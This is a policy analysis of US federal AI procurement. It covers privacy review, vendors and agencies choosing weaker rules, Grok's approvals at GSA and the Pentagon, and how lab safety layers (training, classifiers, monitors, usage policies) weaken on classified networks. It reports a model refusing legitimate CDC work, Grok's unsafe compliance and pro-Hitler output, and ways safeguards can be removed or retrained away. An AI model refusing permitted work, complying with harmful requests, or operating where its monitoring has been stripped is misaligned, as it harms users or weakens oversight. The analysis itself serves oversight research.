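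Privacy review is less reassuring. The E-Government Act of 2002 requires agencies to assess the privacy effects of new systems that handle personal information. According to Mackler, government records show that the immigration service expanded its tool for flagging asylum applications to nationwide use before officials had approved the tool's privacy assessment. Applicants are not told when the tool flags them, according to the service's training materials. The assessment requirement doesn't apply to national security systems. Privacy assessments also concentrate on how an agency handles data, so a tool that is often wrong could still be approved. GAO found that OMB's guidance did not fully address eight of 10 AI privacy challenges that experts had identified.

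Inspectors usually review a tool after an agency has started using it, and they can recommend changes but not order them. Homeland Security's inspector general found that the department had not done enough to show that its AI met the required practices. That finding is useful evidence, but it can't replace testing each tool before agents rely on it.

General law is weakest when nobody knows that a model is making mistakes. An official who trusts a faulty AI summary may not be breaking any law, and the person harmed may never find out that AI was involved.

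The government could close some gaps under existing law, for example by suspending any system that lacks a completed, public privacy assessment, as Mackler proposes. Secret systems would need a classified version of that rule. For either rule to work, someone outside the office that wants the tool would need the power to turn it off.

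## Choosing the agency or channel with the weaker rule

Because agencies' rules differ, a vendor may be able to choose which rules it faces by deciding where to sell first. An agency can sometimes do the same by deciding how to buy a model or what to call a project. Arbitrage means choosing among agencies, contracts or networks to face the weaker rule. A choice can easily look like arbitrage, but this is hard to prove because it depends on motive.

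Several legitimate activities can look like arbitrage from outside. A vendor that cuts its price to win a Pentagon contract is competing, and one that asks Congress to drop a testing requirement is lobbying to change the rule. A civilian department that puts a tool for translating secret cables on a classified network is choosing the rules that suit the work, even if they involve less paperwork. But it would be arbitrage if the department moved a tool for screening job applicants to that network mainly to avoid an impact assessment.

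Three conditions make arbitrage possible:

1. The rules differ enough to affect someone's costs or freedom.
2. The vendor or agency has a real choice. A company whose only product screens benefit claims can't take it to a submarine fleet instead.
3. The benefit carries over. Either other agencies accept the approval a vendor got under the weaker rule, or the weaker channel brings in enough money on its own.

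### How vendors and agencies can choose

In *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), GAO examined 44 contracts and agreements behind 13 federal AI purchases and found that agencies bought AI in many different ways. Many agencies order from GSA's schedules, which are catalogs of preapproved vendors and prices. Others use an existing contract, set up by their own department or another, or write a new one. In some cases a company offered AI to an agency that had no specific requirement for it. An agency will have trouble testing whether a model works if it hasn't decided what to use the model for.

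A vendor can also reach the government through another company. In August 2025 GSA was studying Grok 3, a model from Elon Musk's xAI, through Microsoft's cloud, according to FedScoop's *Government coders are studying whether major AI models, including Grok, output hate speech*. GSA's chief AI officer, Zach Whitman, said the agency was only measuring the model. But an office with a similar cloud contract might be able to use a model that its agency had never evaluated. The same can happen when a vendor sells through an integrator such as Palantir, because the agency may evaluate the combined system without looking closely at the model inside it.

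Another route is an "other transaction agreement," a flexible contract that Congress allows certain agencies to use outside the normal procurement regulations. GAO found that agencies had used such agreements to develop more advanced AI. They suit companies that don't want to set up a department just for federal paperwork. They also leave out standard clauses unless the agency negotiates them back in. A vendor might prefer this route for either reason, and the signed agreement would not show which.

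The simplest way for an agency to get a weaker rule is to buy from the vendor with the fewest limits on use. It can also borrow another agency's contract, if the contract is open to outsiders, and accept the terms that agency negotiated. For example, an office that didn't want GSA's AI clause could look for a contract that GSA doesn't run. President Trump has made this harder by ordering agencies to consolidate their purchasing in GSA, but consolidation also spreads any weak term in a GSA contract to more agencies.

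Finally, an agency can treat a project as national security work, which is easiest for an office already on a classified network.

### A vendor with two customers

Suppose a vendor has enough staff to go through only one agency's review this year. The strict agency's review costs $6 million, mostly for testing, and passing it opens up sales worth $10 million after other expenses. The lenient agency's review costs $2 million and opens up $9 million, so the vendor would make $3 million more by choosing it. These figures are invented, but they show how much the vendor's choice depends on where each agency's approval is accepted.

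| Which approvals carry over | Profit from the strict review | Profit from the lenient review |
|---|---|---|
| None | $4 million | $7 million |
| Only the strict agency's | $13 million | $7 million |
| Both | $13 million | $17 million |

If neither agency accepts the other's approval, the vendor chooses the lenient agency, even though the strict one is the bigger customer. If the lenient agency accepts the strict agency's approval, the vendor chooses the strict review, because a $6 million review then gives it access to $19 million in sales. The strict review costs $4 million more than the lenient one and adds $10 million in sales. If the strict agency's business were worth only $3 million, the vendor would still choose the lenient review.

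When agencies accept each other's approvals, the most lenient review becomes the cheapest way into all of them, and vendors have no financial reason to take a stricter one. Reciprocity therefore discourages arbitrage only if the more lenient agency accepts the stricter agency's approval and not the other way around. If the stricter agency does accept the lenient agency's approval, it has to add its own requirements, as the Pentagon does when it starts from a FedRAMP assessment.

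The table also assumes that the vendor will pass. Suppose its model is poor, with a 50% chance of passing the strict review and a 95% chance of passing the lenient one. Even if the strict approval counts everywhere, the vendor can expect to make $3.5 million from the strict review and about $6.6 million from the lenient one. So vendors would tend to take the worst models to the agency least likely to notice their faults.

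### Grok at GSA

xAI's chatbot, Grok, is the most prominent possible case of arbitrage. Federal evaluators reportedly had serious concerns about it, and the Pentagon approved it for classified networks anyway. xAI is now part of SpaceX, another of Musk's companies.

GSA and xAI representatives met in June 2025. The next month, Grok produced antisemitic and pro-Hitler posts on the social network X, after someone apparently added an instruction to "not shy away" from certain claims. In August, GSA added Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT to its main schedule, but not Grok. FedScoop's *Grok for Government appears stalled for now* reported that a large reseller had stopped listing Grok for federal buyers. GSA said its review was continuing.

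Whitman had said that GSA's testers tried a model without a system prompt (the standing instructions that shape its answers), then with an ordinary one, then with one designed to make it misbehave. A GSA official later said that the agency's AI safety team had tested Grok 3 and Grok 4 for systemic bias and tried to reproduce the reported problems. The office that reviewed the results decided that agencies could use Grok 4 within the team's guidelines, according to FedScoop's *xAI strikes GSA deal for Grok after weeks of speculation*.

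In September GSA (2025) offered federal agencies Grok 4 and a faster version for 42 cents per agency until March 2027. The deal included help from xAI engineers and an "upgrade path" to subscriptions that aligned with FedRAMP and the Pentagon's impact levels. Other labs had similar offers at a dollar or less, so the price alone isn't evidence of special treatment.

GSA staff later reached a harsher conclusion. In February 2026, the Wall Street Journal's *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot* quoted an internal report that Grok's failures "reflect a broader tendency toward unsafe compliance in unguarded configurations." People familiar with the matter told the paper that GSA had kept Grok off its USAi service largely because of safety concerns. Officials had been told to put xAI's logo on the site, but the model still wasn't available there.

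The two GSA findings don't necessarily conflict. "Unguarded" probably means without protective instructions or filters, and a model that behaves badly without them may be acceptable once good ones are added. The September decision also came before Grok's image tools caused a scandal over nonconsensual sexual images. Lawfare argued that federal guidance requires agencies to reassess a system that presents a serious risk instead of relying on earlier approvals.

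GSA was therefore selling other agencies a model that it wouldn't offer on its own service. An agency that wanted Grok could buy it through GSA's contract, but would have to provide many of the safeguards itself.

### Grok at the Pentagon

Some of the strongest reported objections to Grok came from defense officials. The Wall Street Journal reported that the NSA reviewed several models in November 2024 and found security concerns with Grok that it didn't find with others, including Claude. The Pentagon's AI office declined to pursue Grok under President Biden, partly because of weak safeguards and poor information about its training data. Later, a team led by the Pentagon's Responsible AI chief, Matthew Johnson, circulated memos about Grok's safety problems. Johnson left in February 2026, partly because he thought safety had become an afterthought, according to people familiar with the matter.

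These accounts come mostly from anonymous sources in one newspaper. They suggest that both civilian and military officials had doubts, and that their leaders went ahead anyway.

The Pentagon's decisions are better documented. In July 2025 it awarded Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI agreements worth up to $200 million each, as Albon (2025) reported in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*. In February 2026 a defense official confirmed that xAI had agreed to let the military use Grok in classified systems, according to Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026). xAI had accepted the "all lawful use" standard that Anthropic was refusing.

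In May, the Pentagon approved eight companies, including SpaceX, for secret and more highly classified networks. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some of the eight were still finalizing their contracts, and the announcements gave no date for when the models would be available, so the approval doesn't show that anyone was using Grok on a classified network by then.

The Pentagon decided separately to add Grok to the unclassified GenAI.mil platform. It had planned to do so in early 2026, according to the Department of War's *The War Department to Expand AI Arsenal on GenAI.mil With xAI*, but didn't add it until August 31. ChatGPT joined the same day, as Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*, so the delay probably had little to do with problems specific to Grok.

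The Department of War announced that Grok was accredited at Impact Level 5 for controlled unclassified information and suggested using it for market research and supply chain management. It did not mention any test of Grok's answers. The department may have run one, since it had tested new versions of Claude before operational use, but it has not published any results for Grok.

### Whether this was arbitrage

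There is little evidence that xAI sought out a weaker rule. The Pentagon's security requirements are at least as demanding as the civilian ones, so any weakness would have to be in how the Pentagon tested the model's behavior, which isn't publicly known. xAI was also pursuing both GSA and the Pentagon in the same summer, so it didn't obviously go to one to avoid the other.

There is also little sign that the Pentagon's approval helped xAI at other agencies. Reuters' *Grok falls flat in Washington* (2026) counted more than 400 AI uses with a named vendor in the 2025 federal inventories. Three involved xAI or Grok, and 234 involved technology based on OpenAI's models. The figures leave out the Pentagon, and many other inventory entries don't name a vendor. In April 2026 xAI also lost a bid at Veterans Affairs because Grok didn't meet the department's requirements, according to a person familiar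 with the matter.

The Agriculture Department's sponsorship of xAI's application for FedRAMP High, the program's strictest level, does fit the pattern. Three of the department's technology staff told Reuters they weren't aware of anyone there using Grok. An agency that hardly uses a product has less reason to examine it closely, and other agencies can reuse an approval it sponsors. However, FedRAMP's controls are the same whoever the sponsor is, and an outside assessor still has to test them.

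Political influence may explain more than arbitrage does. In August 2025 a senior official at GSA, the civilian agency under pressure, told staff that Grok "needs to go back on the schedule ASAP per the WH," according to emails that WIRED obtained and Engadget's *The White House reportedly ordered xAI's Grok to be approved* summarized. Musk's cost-cutting team, the Department of Government Efficiency, had also told Homeland Security officials to use Grok before their department approved it, which meant ignoring a rule rather than choosing a weaker one.

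The Pentagon also had practical reasons to want Grok. Until February 2026 Claude was the only model available on its most sensitive systems, and the Pentagon was about to exclude Anthropic. Under Secretary Emil Michael told CNBC it was "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner." Officials had also found Grok good at imitating an adversary, which is useful in war games.

The evidence of arbitrage by the Pentagon is stronger. Hegseth's January memorandum had made any-lawful-use terms the department's policy, and xAI accepted them. This fits the definition of arbitrage, because the Pentagon was choosing among contracts partly to face fewer restrictions. But it did so openly, and its leaders thought the restrictions were improper. A buyer is normally free to prefer the supplier with better terms.

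It is harder to tell how much safety or quality the Pentagon gave up for those terms. Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon AI official now at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told The Wall Street Journal that he didn't consider Grok and Claude peers across all the capabilities the military needed. If officials knew this and approved Grok as a second model for limited jobs, the trade may have been reasonable. It would be much more worrying if they disregarded the NSA's findings because xAI had agreed to the contract.

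### What documents would settle it

In March, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) asked Hegseth for records including the classified-use agreement, the Pentagon's messages with xAI, GSA and the NSA, and a summary of how the Pentagon had dealt with each concern. She also asked whether the Pentagon had tested Grok as it does in other purchases. In July, she asked for the contract terms of all eight companies and the criteria for selecting them, and asked whether any had received an offer that Anthropic did not. She wrote that the Pentagon had still given no details beyond permission for "lawful operational use."

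The selection records would be the most useful for judging whether the Pentagon engaged in arbitrage. If officials gave xAI credit for accepting any lawful use and ignored poor test results, that would be good evidence that it did. A report showing that Grok had passed the same tests as its competitors would be strong evidence against arbitrage.

Judging whether xAI chose an agency for its weaker rule would require the company's own planning documents, which the Pentagon probably doesn't have. The commission that Congress set up to investigate the 2008 financial crisis found such a document from Countrywide, a mortgage lender that had switched its main regulator to the Office of Thrift Supervision before the crisis. The internal paper described the thrift office's oversight as less intrusive than the Federal Reserve's. A similar xAI memo comparing GSA's tests with the Pentagon's would be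 strong evidence, but none is public.

When an agency labels a project as national security work, investigators could compare the day officials learned that they needed an impact assessment with the day they declared the system exempt. If the exemption came soon afterward and the work hadn't changed, investigators would have good reason to ask for an explanation.

### When competition raises standards

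Choice among agencies doesn't always favor the weakest rule. In 1974 the law professor William Cary argued that American states were in a "race for the bottom", using lax corporate law to attract companies. Ralph Winter, another law professor, replied in 1977 that investors would pay less for shares in companies with poor legal protections, so states had a reason to offer good law.

Winter's argument could apply to AI if buyers value approval under a strict standard. xAI's experience gives it some support, since the company was seeking FedRAMP High after eight months of weak civilian sales. The head of one business software company told Reuters that the government's lack of interest in Grok would be a red flag for some corporate buyers. A demanding agency can therefore influence a vendor even if it has no power over the vendor's other customers.

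This works only if buyers can tell a strict approval from a lenient one. They can look up a cloud service's FedRAMP level, but they usually can't see how a model performed in another agency's tests. A vendor that fails a confidential evaluation at one agency can apply to another that doesn't know about the failure. After the financial crisis, Congress abolished the Office of Thrift Supervision and limited troubled banks' ability to switch regulators. A milder rule for AI would let vendors apply wherever they liked but require them to disclose their earlier federal test results, including failures.

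## What remains of a lab's safety commitments on classified networks

A lab that releases a frontier model to the public usually makes safety commitments, which are promises about how it will test, restrict, monitor or report on the model. The lab can keep some of them just as well on a classified network. Others depend on the government's cooperation, and a few become impossible because the lab can no longer see what its model is doing.

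The Pentagon has changed its main AI supplier since its dispute with Anthropic. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that about 90% of the Pentagon's classified AI work had moved off Anthropic's models by September 10, 2026, and that officials expected to move the rest by the end of that month. Users of the Maven targeting and planning software now work with ChatGPT and Grok instead of Claude. But Claude is still the best-documented case, because Anthropic's lawsuit forced both sides to describe how the military had been using it.

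### Six layers of commitment

Training shapes how a model behaves, including what it refuses to do. These effects are stored in the model's weights, so every copy has them and no setting can turn them off. Someone who has the weights can weaken the effects with further training, and users might notice only that the model has become more compliant.

Safeguards outside the model are less likely to carry over to a classified network. A typical one is a classifier, a smaller program that reads prompts and answers and flags or blocks the harmful ones. It works on a classified network only if someone installs it there, and whoever runs the servers may be able to remove it or change its settings. Most users wouldn't know, because they see no sign of a classifier until it blocks something.

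A usage policy applies if the contract includes it, and the lab and the government can agree to change it without modifying the software. If an official breaks the policy, colleagues may notice, but the lab probably won't unless it is monitoring the model.

On a commercial service, a lab can look for suspicious patterns across many accounts and suspend a customer who misuses the model. On a classified network, this monitoring requires either a connection to the network or company staff with security clearances. The government can end it by denying both, though the lab would at least know that it could no longer monitor how the model is used.

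The other two layers concern the lab's own conduct. Under its safety framework, a lab tests a model for dangerous capabilities before release and decides what protections the model needs. The results still apply to the tested version on a classified network, but further training for government users can make them outdated. Labs also publish safety reports on their models. The report on a commercial model stays public whatever the Pentagon does with its copy, but much about a secret deployment may be classified, and the public can't request a report on a version it doesn't know exists.

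### What the court found about Claude Gov

The Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, in March 2025 through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. In her August 2026 order, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California compared Claude Gov's protections with the three that commercial Claude has: training, safeguards that detect and sometimes stop harmful activity, and a usage policy.

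Claude Gov kept some of the training. When Anthropic announced the models in June 2025, it said that they refused less often when working with classified information and had gone through the same safety testing as its other models.

The safeguards lose most of their effect on classified networks. Claude Gov has a monitor that scores prompts for risk, but the monitor can't block a request or change the model's answer. Anthropic can't see the scores or the prompts, so the scores are useful only if someone in the government or a government contractor reads them and acts on them.

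The usage policy was looser too. In 2024 Anthropic said that its exceptions for government agencies did not extend to weapons design or malicious cyber operations, but by January 2026 its military terms allowed offensive cyber operations. Anthropic banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but it had no technical way to enforce these bans and could not directly see how the Pentagon used the model.

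Suppose an analyst had asked Claude Gov to build profiles of 100,000 Americans, in breach of the ban on mass surveillance. The model might have refused because of its training. If it hadn't, the monitor might have given the prompt a high score, but the analyst would still have received the profiles. Anthropic would have learned about the breach only if somebody had told the company.

A lab may know little about how the military uses its models. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) reports that Bloomberg News asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, whether the company's tools had played a part in an American airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren. He said he did not know. The Wall Street Journal had reported in March that US Central Command used Anthropic's models in the bombing of Iran, including to identify targets. That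 use would not necessarily have broken Anthropic's terms, which banned letting the AI itself choose a target and launch a strike. But the company couldn't have told from its own records whether an officer had made the choice.

Anthropic can't change a model once the Pentagon has installed it, even to repair it. This protects the military from an unwelcome change in the middle of an operation. But if someone discovers a way around the model's training, the classified copy stays vulnerable until the Pentagon accepts a replacement. By contrast, Anthropic added a new filter to the commercial version of Fable 5 within weeks.

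Most of these technical facts come from a declaration by Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector. Anthropic had a strong reason to emphasize its lack of control, because the Pentagon was accusing it of being able to sabotage Claude. But the government did not rebut the declaration, and its lawyers relied on his description of the Pentagon's testing in their own argument. The facts also fit how isolated networks normally work, so they are probably right.

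### The refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention

The government's best example of a model refusing legitimate work came from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which used the commercial version of Claude in 2025. Epidemiologists have to ask about dangerous pathogens, and safeguards meant for the general public flag such questions, which may well have caused the refusals.

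The government's lawyers cited the episode repeatedly in the California case. Lin was unimpressed, because nothing in the record suggested the CDC thought Anthropic had been malicious or even negligent. The record also contains no complaint from the CDC about the outcome. An email from Anthropic's negotiations with the Pentagon described the problem as "almost resolved."

The episode is decent evidence that a lab's standard safeguards can be wrong for a government customer. But the military was using different models under different terms, so the episode is weak evidence that Claude would have failed the military. Anthropic said that, apart from the argument over usage limits, its government customers had given it only positive feedback on Claude's performance.

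A lab is more likely to hear about refusals than about answers its model should have refused. A scientist complains when a refusal stops their work, but a user who gets such an answer has no reason to complain and may not realize that anything went wrong. On a commercial service, the lab's monitoring can catch some of these cases. The lab can't monitor use this way on a classified network, so nearly all the feedback it gets there will push it toward fewer refusals, whether or not fewer would be better.

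### What OpenAI kept

OpenAI reached its agreement for classified networks on February 27, 2026, the day the government cut off Anthropic. In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), OpenAI claimed to have kept more safety layers than any earlier lab. The statement combines quotations from the contract with the company's own description of it. The quotations deserve more trust because the Pentagon agreed to those clauses.

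According to the quoted text, the Pentagon may use OpenAI's system for "all lawful purposes," consistent with operational requirements and established safety and oversight protocols. The system may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons doesn't ban weapons that select their own targets, so this clause doesn't clearly keep the system out of them.

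The surveillance terms became stronger after public criticism. The first version prohibited "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. On March 2 OpenAI published additional language that prohibits deliberately tracking or monitoring Americans, including with personal data that the government buys. This covers purchased phone location data, which current law leaves largely unrestricted, so it restricts the government more than a clause allowing any lawful use would.

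The new language applies only to "intentional" or "deliberate" surveillance. If a command searched a foreign database for spies and the model also produced files on the Americans in it, lawyers could argue about whether that was deliberate. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Pentagon in a July letter whether its classified agreements allow this sort of incidental surveillance.

OpenAI also said that later changes in law or policy would not loosen these limits, because the contract refers to the rules as they exist today. The quoted text supports this for the autonomous weapons directive, which it cites by its 2023 date. Other references are undated, including those to "Department policy" on human control and "applicable" Pentagon directives on intelligence. A court might read those to mean whatever policy is in force at the time. The difference could matter soon, because the White House ordered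 the Pentagon to update the weapons directive by September 2026.

OpenAI's strongest protections appear only in its own description of the agreement. The company said it keeps "full discretion" over its safety stack, the technical safeguards around the model, and can run and update its own classifiers to check whether anyone crosses its limits. It promised not to supply models without safety training. OpenAI also said the Pentagon had affirmed that defense intelligence agencies such as the NSA would not use the service without a new agreement.

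The model runs only in the cloud, not on "edge devices" such as a computer inside a drone. That cloud can be classified and isolated from the internet. OpenAI argued that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board. This is convincing for a drone that has to keep working when an enemy jams its radio, but less so for a drone that stays in contact with a data center, or for a system in the data center that chooses targets for many weapons at once.

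In an internal memo that The Information obtained and Lin's order quoted, Amodei called the agreed "safety layer" "safety theater." OpenAI wrote that other labs had reduced their technical safeguards and relied mainly on usage policies. The court's findings on Claude Gov largely support OpenAI's criticism. Whether Amodei's criticism was fair depends on contract terms that are still not public.

### What the released contracts add

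The Intercept (2026) complained in March that OpenAI had published only snippets of its agreement, so outsiders had to take its claims on trust. The Intercept then sued for the records and obtained more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted, on the Pentagon's contracts with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Only one of the documents, OpenAI's, reflects a deployment on classified networks.

That document, an amendment dated February 27, confirms part of OpenAI's account. Company engineers will work inside the military and can go to sites such as combatant commands, the headquarters that run military operations. According to The Intercept, their job under the contract is to help government employees install and use the system. OpenAI had also promised that security-cleared safety and alignment researchers would be "in the loop." Engineers who help officers use the system aren't necessarily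 watching for misuse and may not have the authority to stop it.

The amendment has a section called "System Oversight," which might settle the question, but the government redacted all of it. The documents on Google and xAI contain no such section. Its absence proves little, because the government had not yet released the two companies' agreements for classified networks.

Another document raised doubts about OpenAI's training layer. In *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, Biddle (2026) reports that an updated contract labeled P00003 includes a clause seeking a special version of the technology with "minimal refusal rates." A separate document, which both sides signed on February 6, indicates that OpenAI accepted an updated contract with that label.

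OpenAI and the Pentagon both deny that the clause was in the final agreement. OpenAI said the Pentagon proposed it in a draft and agreed to remove it after the company rejected it. But The Intercept had requested only final contracts, and none of the released documents is labeled a draft. A government lawyer at first confirmed that the document was the signed version. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation and said the Pentagon needed more time to investigate.

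OpenAI's explanation is plausible, because labels on contract drafts do get mixed up, and an unredacted copy of the signed version would show whether it is correct. At a minimum, the Pentagon wanted a model that seldom refused. An any-lawful-use clause can't guarantee that, because refusals depend on how the lab trains the model and sets its filters.

OpenAI's control over its safeguards may also conflict with NSPM-11, the June 2026 memorandum that requires companies to get government approval before they materially change a model that national security personnel depend on. A classifier update that started blocking a common type of request could count as a material change. If the Pentagon has to approve such updates, OpenAI no longer has full discretion. Warren asked in July whether the OpenAI contract had changed between February 28 and May 1, so an answer would not cover changes made after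 the memorandum.

### Google, xAI and the other suppliers

Google agreed in late April 2026 to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for any lawful purpose. Fortune (2026) contrasted this with 2018, when an employee revolt led Google to give up its work on Project Maven. About 600 employees signed a letter opposing the new deal, but the company's leaders went ahead with it.

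Google has not published the contract. Most of what outsiders know about its terms comes from a report in The Information, which other outlets summarized. According to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026), Google agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request. If that is right, Google and OpenAI made opposite choices about who controls the safeguards.

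The two companies say they have the same limits, but the wording reporters have quoted from Google's contract is weaker. PYMNTS quoted a clause in which the two sides agree that the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control." Contract lawyers usually write "shall not" when they mean a ban. The phrase about oversight might apply to surveillance as well as weapons, in which case domestic mass surveillance would be acceptable as long as a person supervised it.

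eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* reported that Google also has no right to "control or veto" the government's lawful operational decisions. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, publicly criticized the agreement for relying on "aspirational language with no legal restrictions." This may be slightly too harsh, because a statement of what both sides intend could help Google in a dispute over what the contract allows. But such a statement would be a weak basis for refusing service, especially when the same contract denies Google a veto.

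xAI accepted the "all lawful use" standard in February, and almost nothing else about its terms is public. Warren asked how its February language differed from the later agreements. It might contain limits like OpenAI's or none at all.

| Term | OpenAI | Google | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted uses | All lawful purposes, with limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons (published contract text) | Any lawful use, with softer wording on the same two subjects (press reports) | All lawful uses; any other limits unknown (press reports) |
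| Control of safeguards | OpenAI (company description) | Google adjusts them at the government's request (press reports) | Unknown |
| Where the model runs | Cloud only (company description) | Unknown | Unknown |
| Cleared company staff | Engineers inside the military (released contract); safety researchers (company description) | Unknown | Unknown |

Google sells a version of its cloud that runs without an internet connection, and it announced in 2025 that Gemini would be available on it. If the Pentagon uses that product, Google may be no more able to monitor its model than Anthropic was to monitor Claude Gov.

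The other five companies with classified agreements are Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Oracle, Nvidia and Reflection. Breaking Defense reported that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, described Amazon and Microsoft as infrastructure companies and said the group also included open-source suppliers. A cloud company mostly runs other firms' models, so whether a lab's safety commitments are kept may depend on a host that never agreed to them. The host might control the filters and hold the logs, leaving the lab in control of only the training.

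Suppliers have even less control over open models. Nvidia publishes the weights of some of its models, and Reflection has said it plans to do the same. Once the Pentagon has the weights, it can retrain a model to refuse fewer requests without asking anyone. Reflection had not released a model to the public when Warren wrote in July, so no one could compare the military version's safeguards with those of a commercial version.

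### Safety frameworks and reports

The 2025 editions of the four labs' safety frameworks dealt with government versions of their models briefly or indirectly. xAI's was the most explicit about treating the government differently, suggesting that the company might offer the full functionality of a future Grok only to trusted parties, partners and government agencies. Anthropic's policy allowed a version with reduced safeguards for trusted users if other controls, such as vetting, secure access and monitoring, provided equivalent assurance. OpenAI's listed limiting access to trusted users as one possible protection against misuse.

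These provisions assume that a vetted customer is less dangerous than an anonymous one, which is usually true. But someone still has to check that the alternative controls work. Under Anthropic's test, monitoring can help make up for weaker safeguards. Anthropic can't see Claude Gov's risk scores, however, so it could judge whether the monitor was well designed but not whether anyone was using it.

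Google DeepMind's framework had a different weakness. The February 2025 edition required an internal review before a model with certain dangerous capabilities became generally available. A model that Google supplied only to a classified network would never be generally available, so the company could comply with its framework without doing that review. Classified versions are usually adaptations of commercial models that the lab has already tested. The concern is greater for a version with extra training on military data, or for a model never released to the public.

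A framework is also only a company document, and the company's board or executives can revise it. Labs have often revised theirs, so a version from 2025 may not describe what a company does now.

Some safety reporting continues in private. Under the 2025 agreements that The Intercept obtained, all four labs were to brief the Pentagon on their models' performance, take part in tabletop exercises and forecast the risks of future systems. This could give officials useful warnings that they would never find in a public report. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, objected that labs have a conflict of interest when they report on the risks of their own products, and she wanted independent assessments. Her objection is a good reason not to rely on the briefings alone, but they are still worth keeping because a lab often knows about its model's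 weaknesses before anyone else does.

### Whether California's law yields to federal contracts

California turned some of the labs' promises into legal duties with SB 53, a law that took effect in January 2026. A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. It must also publish a report when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Under the law, deploying a model means making it available to a third party, which on its face includes the Pentagon.

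A developer's contract with a federal body overrides the law only to the extent that the law "strictly conflicts" with the contract's terms. Suppose a lab's framework requires a filter against biological weapons on every model it supplies. If a Pentagon contract requires the lab to remove that filter, the lab can't obey both the law and the contract, so the contract takes precedence. If the contract merely lets the Pentagon use the model for any lawful purpose, the lab can keep the filter and comply with both, so the exception would not excuse it for breaking its framework.

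A contract like the one Google reportedly signed is harder to classify, because a duty to adjust filters on request conflicts with the framework only if the government asks for a change the framework forbids. The exception also might not cover a lab that sells through an integrator such as Palantir, because the integrator then holds the federal contract. No court appears to have decided either question.

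Two other provisions limit the California law's effect on classified networks. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes the federal government's lawful activity, so a lab doesn't have to plan for the harm that a lawful military operation might cause. A developer may also redact its published documents to protect national security or to comply with federal law, though it must keep the full versions for five years and, where it can, explain the redactions.

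Enforcement would also be difficult. Only the state's attorney general can seek penalties, which are at most $1 million per violation, and the attorney general would first have to learn about a breach on a secret network. The lab may not know about the breach either, because a company that can't see its model's prompts will discover very little, and it only has to report incidents it discovers.

SB 53 is probably most useful before the model reaches a classified network. It gives a lab a legal reason to follow its own framework when it trains and tests a government version, and to reject contract terms that would force it to violate that framework. It has much less effect on how officials use the model afterward.

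### Whether government users need fewer refusals

The Pentagon has a good argument for weaker refusals, at least for some users. Bomb disposal teams ask about explosives, and intelligence analysts read terrorist propaganda. These people have training, security clearances and a lawful mission, and they can face discipline or prosecution if they misuse the model. Commercial safeguards are mostly meant to stop criminals and foreign spies, who normally can't get onto a secret network.

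A filter that is worthwhile on a public service could be a serious nuisance to the military on a classified network if harmful requests are much rarer there. Suppose a filter catches 90% of harmful requests and wrongly blocks 2% of legitimate ones. If 100 of every 10,000 requests about pathogens on the public service are harmful, the filter stops 90 of them and blocks 198 legitimate requests, or about two for each harmful one it stops. If only one in 10,000 is harmful on the classified network, the filter still blocks about 200 legitimate requests but stops, on average, less than one harmful one.

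Clearances don't eliminate the risk of misuse. The FBI concluded that a scientist at an Army biodefense laboratory had mailed the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. A trusted insider may have better equipment and more knowledge than a member of the public, so misuse could be very harmful even if it is rare. This is a reason to keep strict limits on a few subjects, such as making a pathogen more contagious, and to give the people who need that information separate access.

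There is reason to keep records when a model stops blocking requests. Claude Gov scores prompts without interfering, which is sensible for trusted users because a commander doesn't lose an answer in an emergency and an investigator can look at unusual prompts later. But the scores have to reach someone independent enough to question the user's superiors, and the public record doesn't show whether that happens.

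The argument from trained users is weaker for the limits that labs have fought hardest to keep. A mass surveillance program could employ only well-trained, fully cleared analysts who follow orders. The labs object to the program itself, so vetting the analysts doesn't address their objection. Training operators also doesn't make a model more reliable at choosing targets, although a skilled operator may catch more of its mistakes. Here, defenders of the Pentagon need to argue instead that elected officials should decide what the military does within the law.

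A low refusal rate is also a crude goal. A lab can reach it by teaching a model to recognize legitimate military work, or by teaching it to agree to almost anything. The Pentagon could tell which by testing the model on 1,000 requests that users are authorized to make and 100 that its own rules prohibit. It might require the model to refuse no more than 10 of the authorized requests and at least 95 of the prohibited ones. The first requirement would have helped the CDC's scientists, and the second would keep the model useful as a check.

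### The layers compared

The table below compares each lab's military version with its commercial one. "Weakened" means that a layer restricts or reveals less than it does commercially, whether or not the change is justified. The Anthropic column describes Claude Gov as the Pentagon used it before excluding the company. Public reporting counts as weakened for all four labs because their safety reports describe their commercial models, and none is known to have published one on its classified version.

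| Layer | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Weakened: fewer refusals (company) | Kept (company) | Unknown | Unknown |
| Safeguards that detect or block misuse | Weakened: scores prompts but can't block them (court record) | Kept (company) | Weakened: adjustable at the government's request (press) | Unknown |
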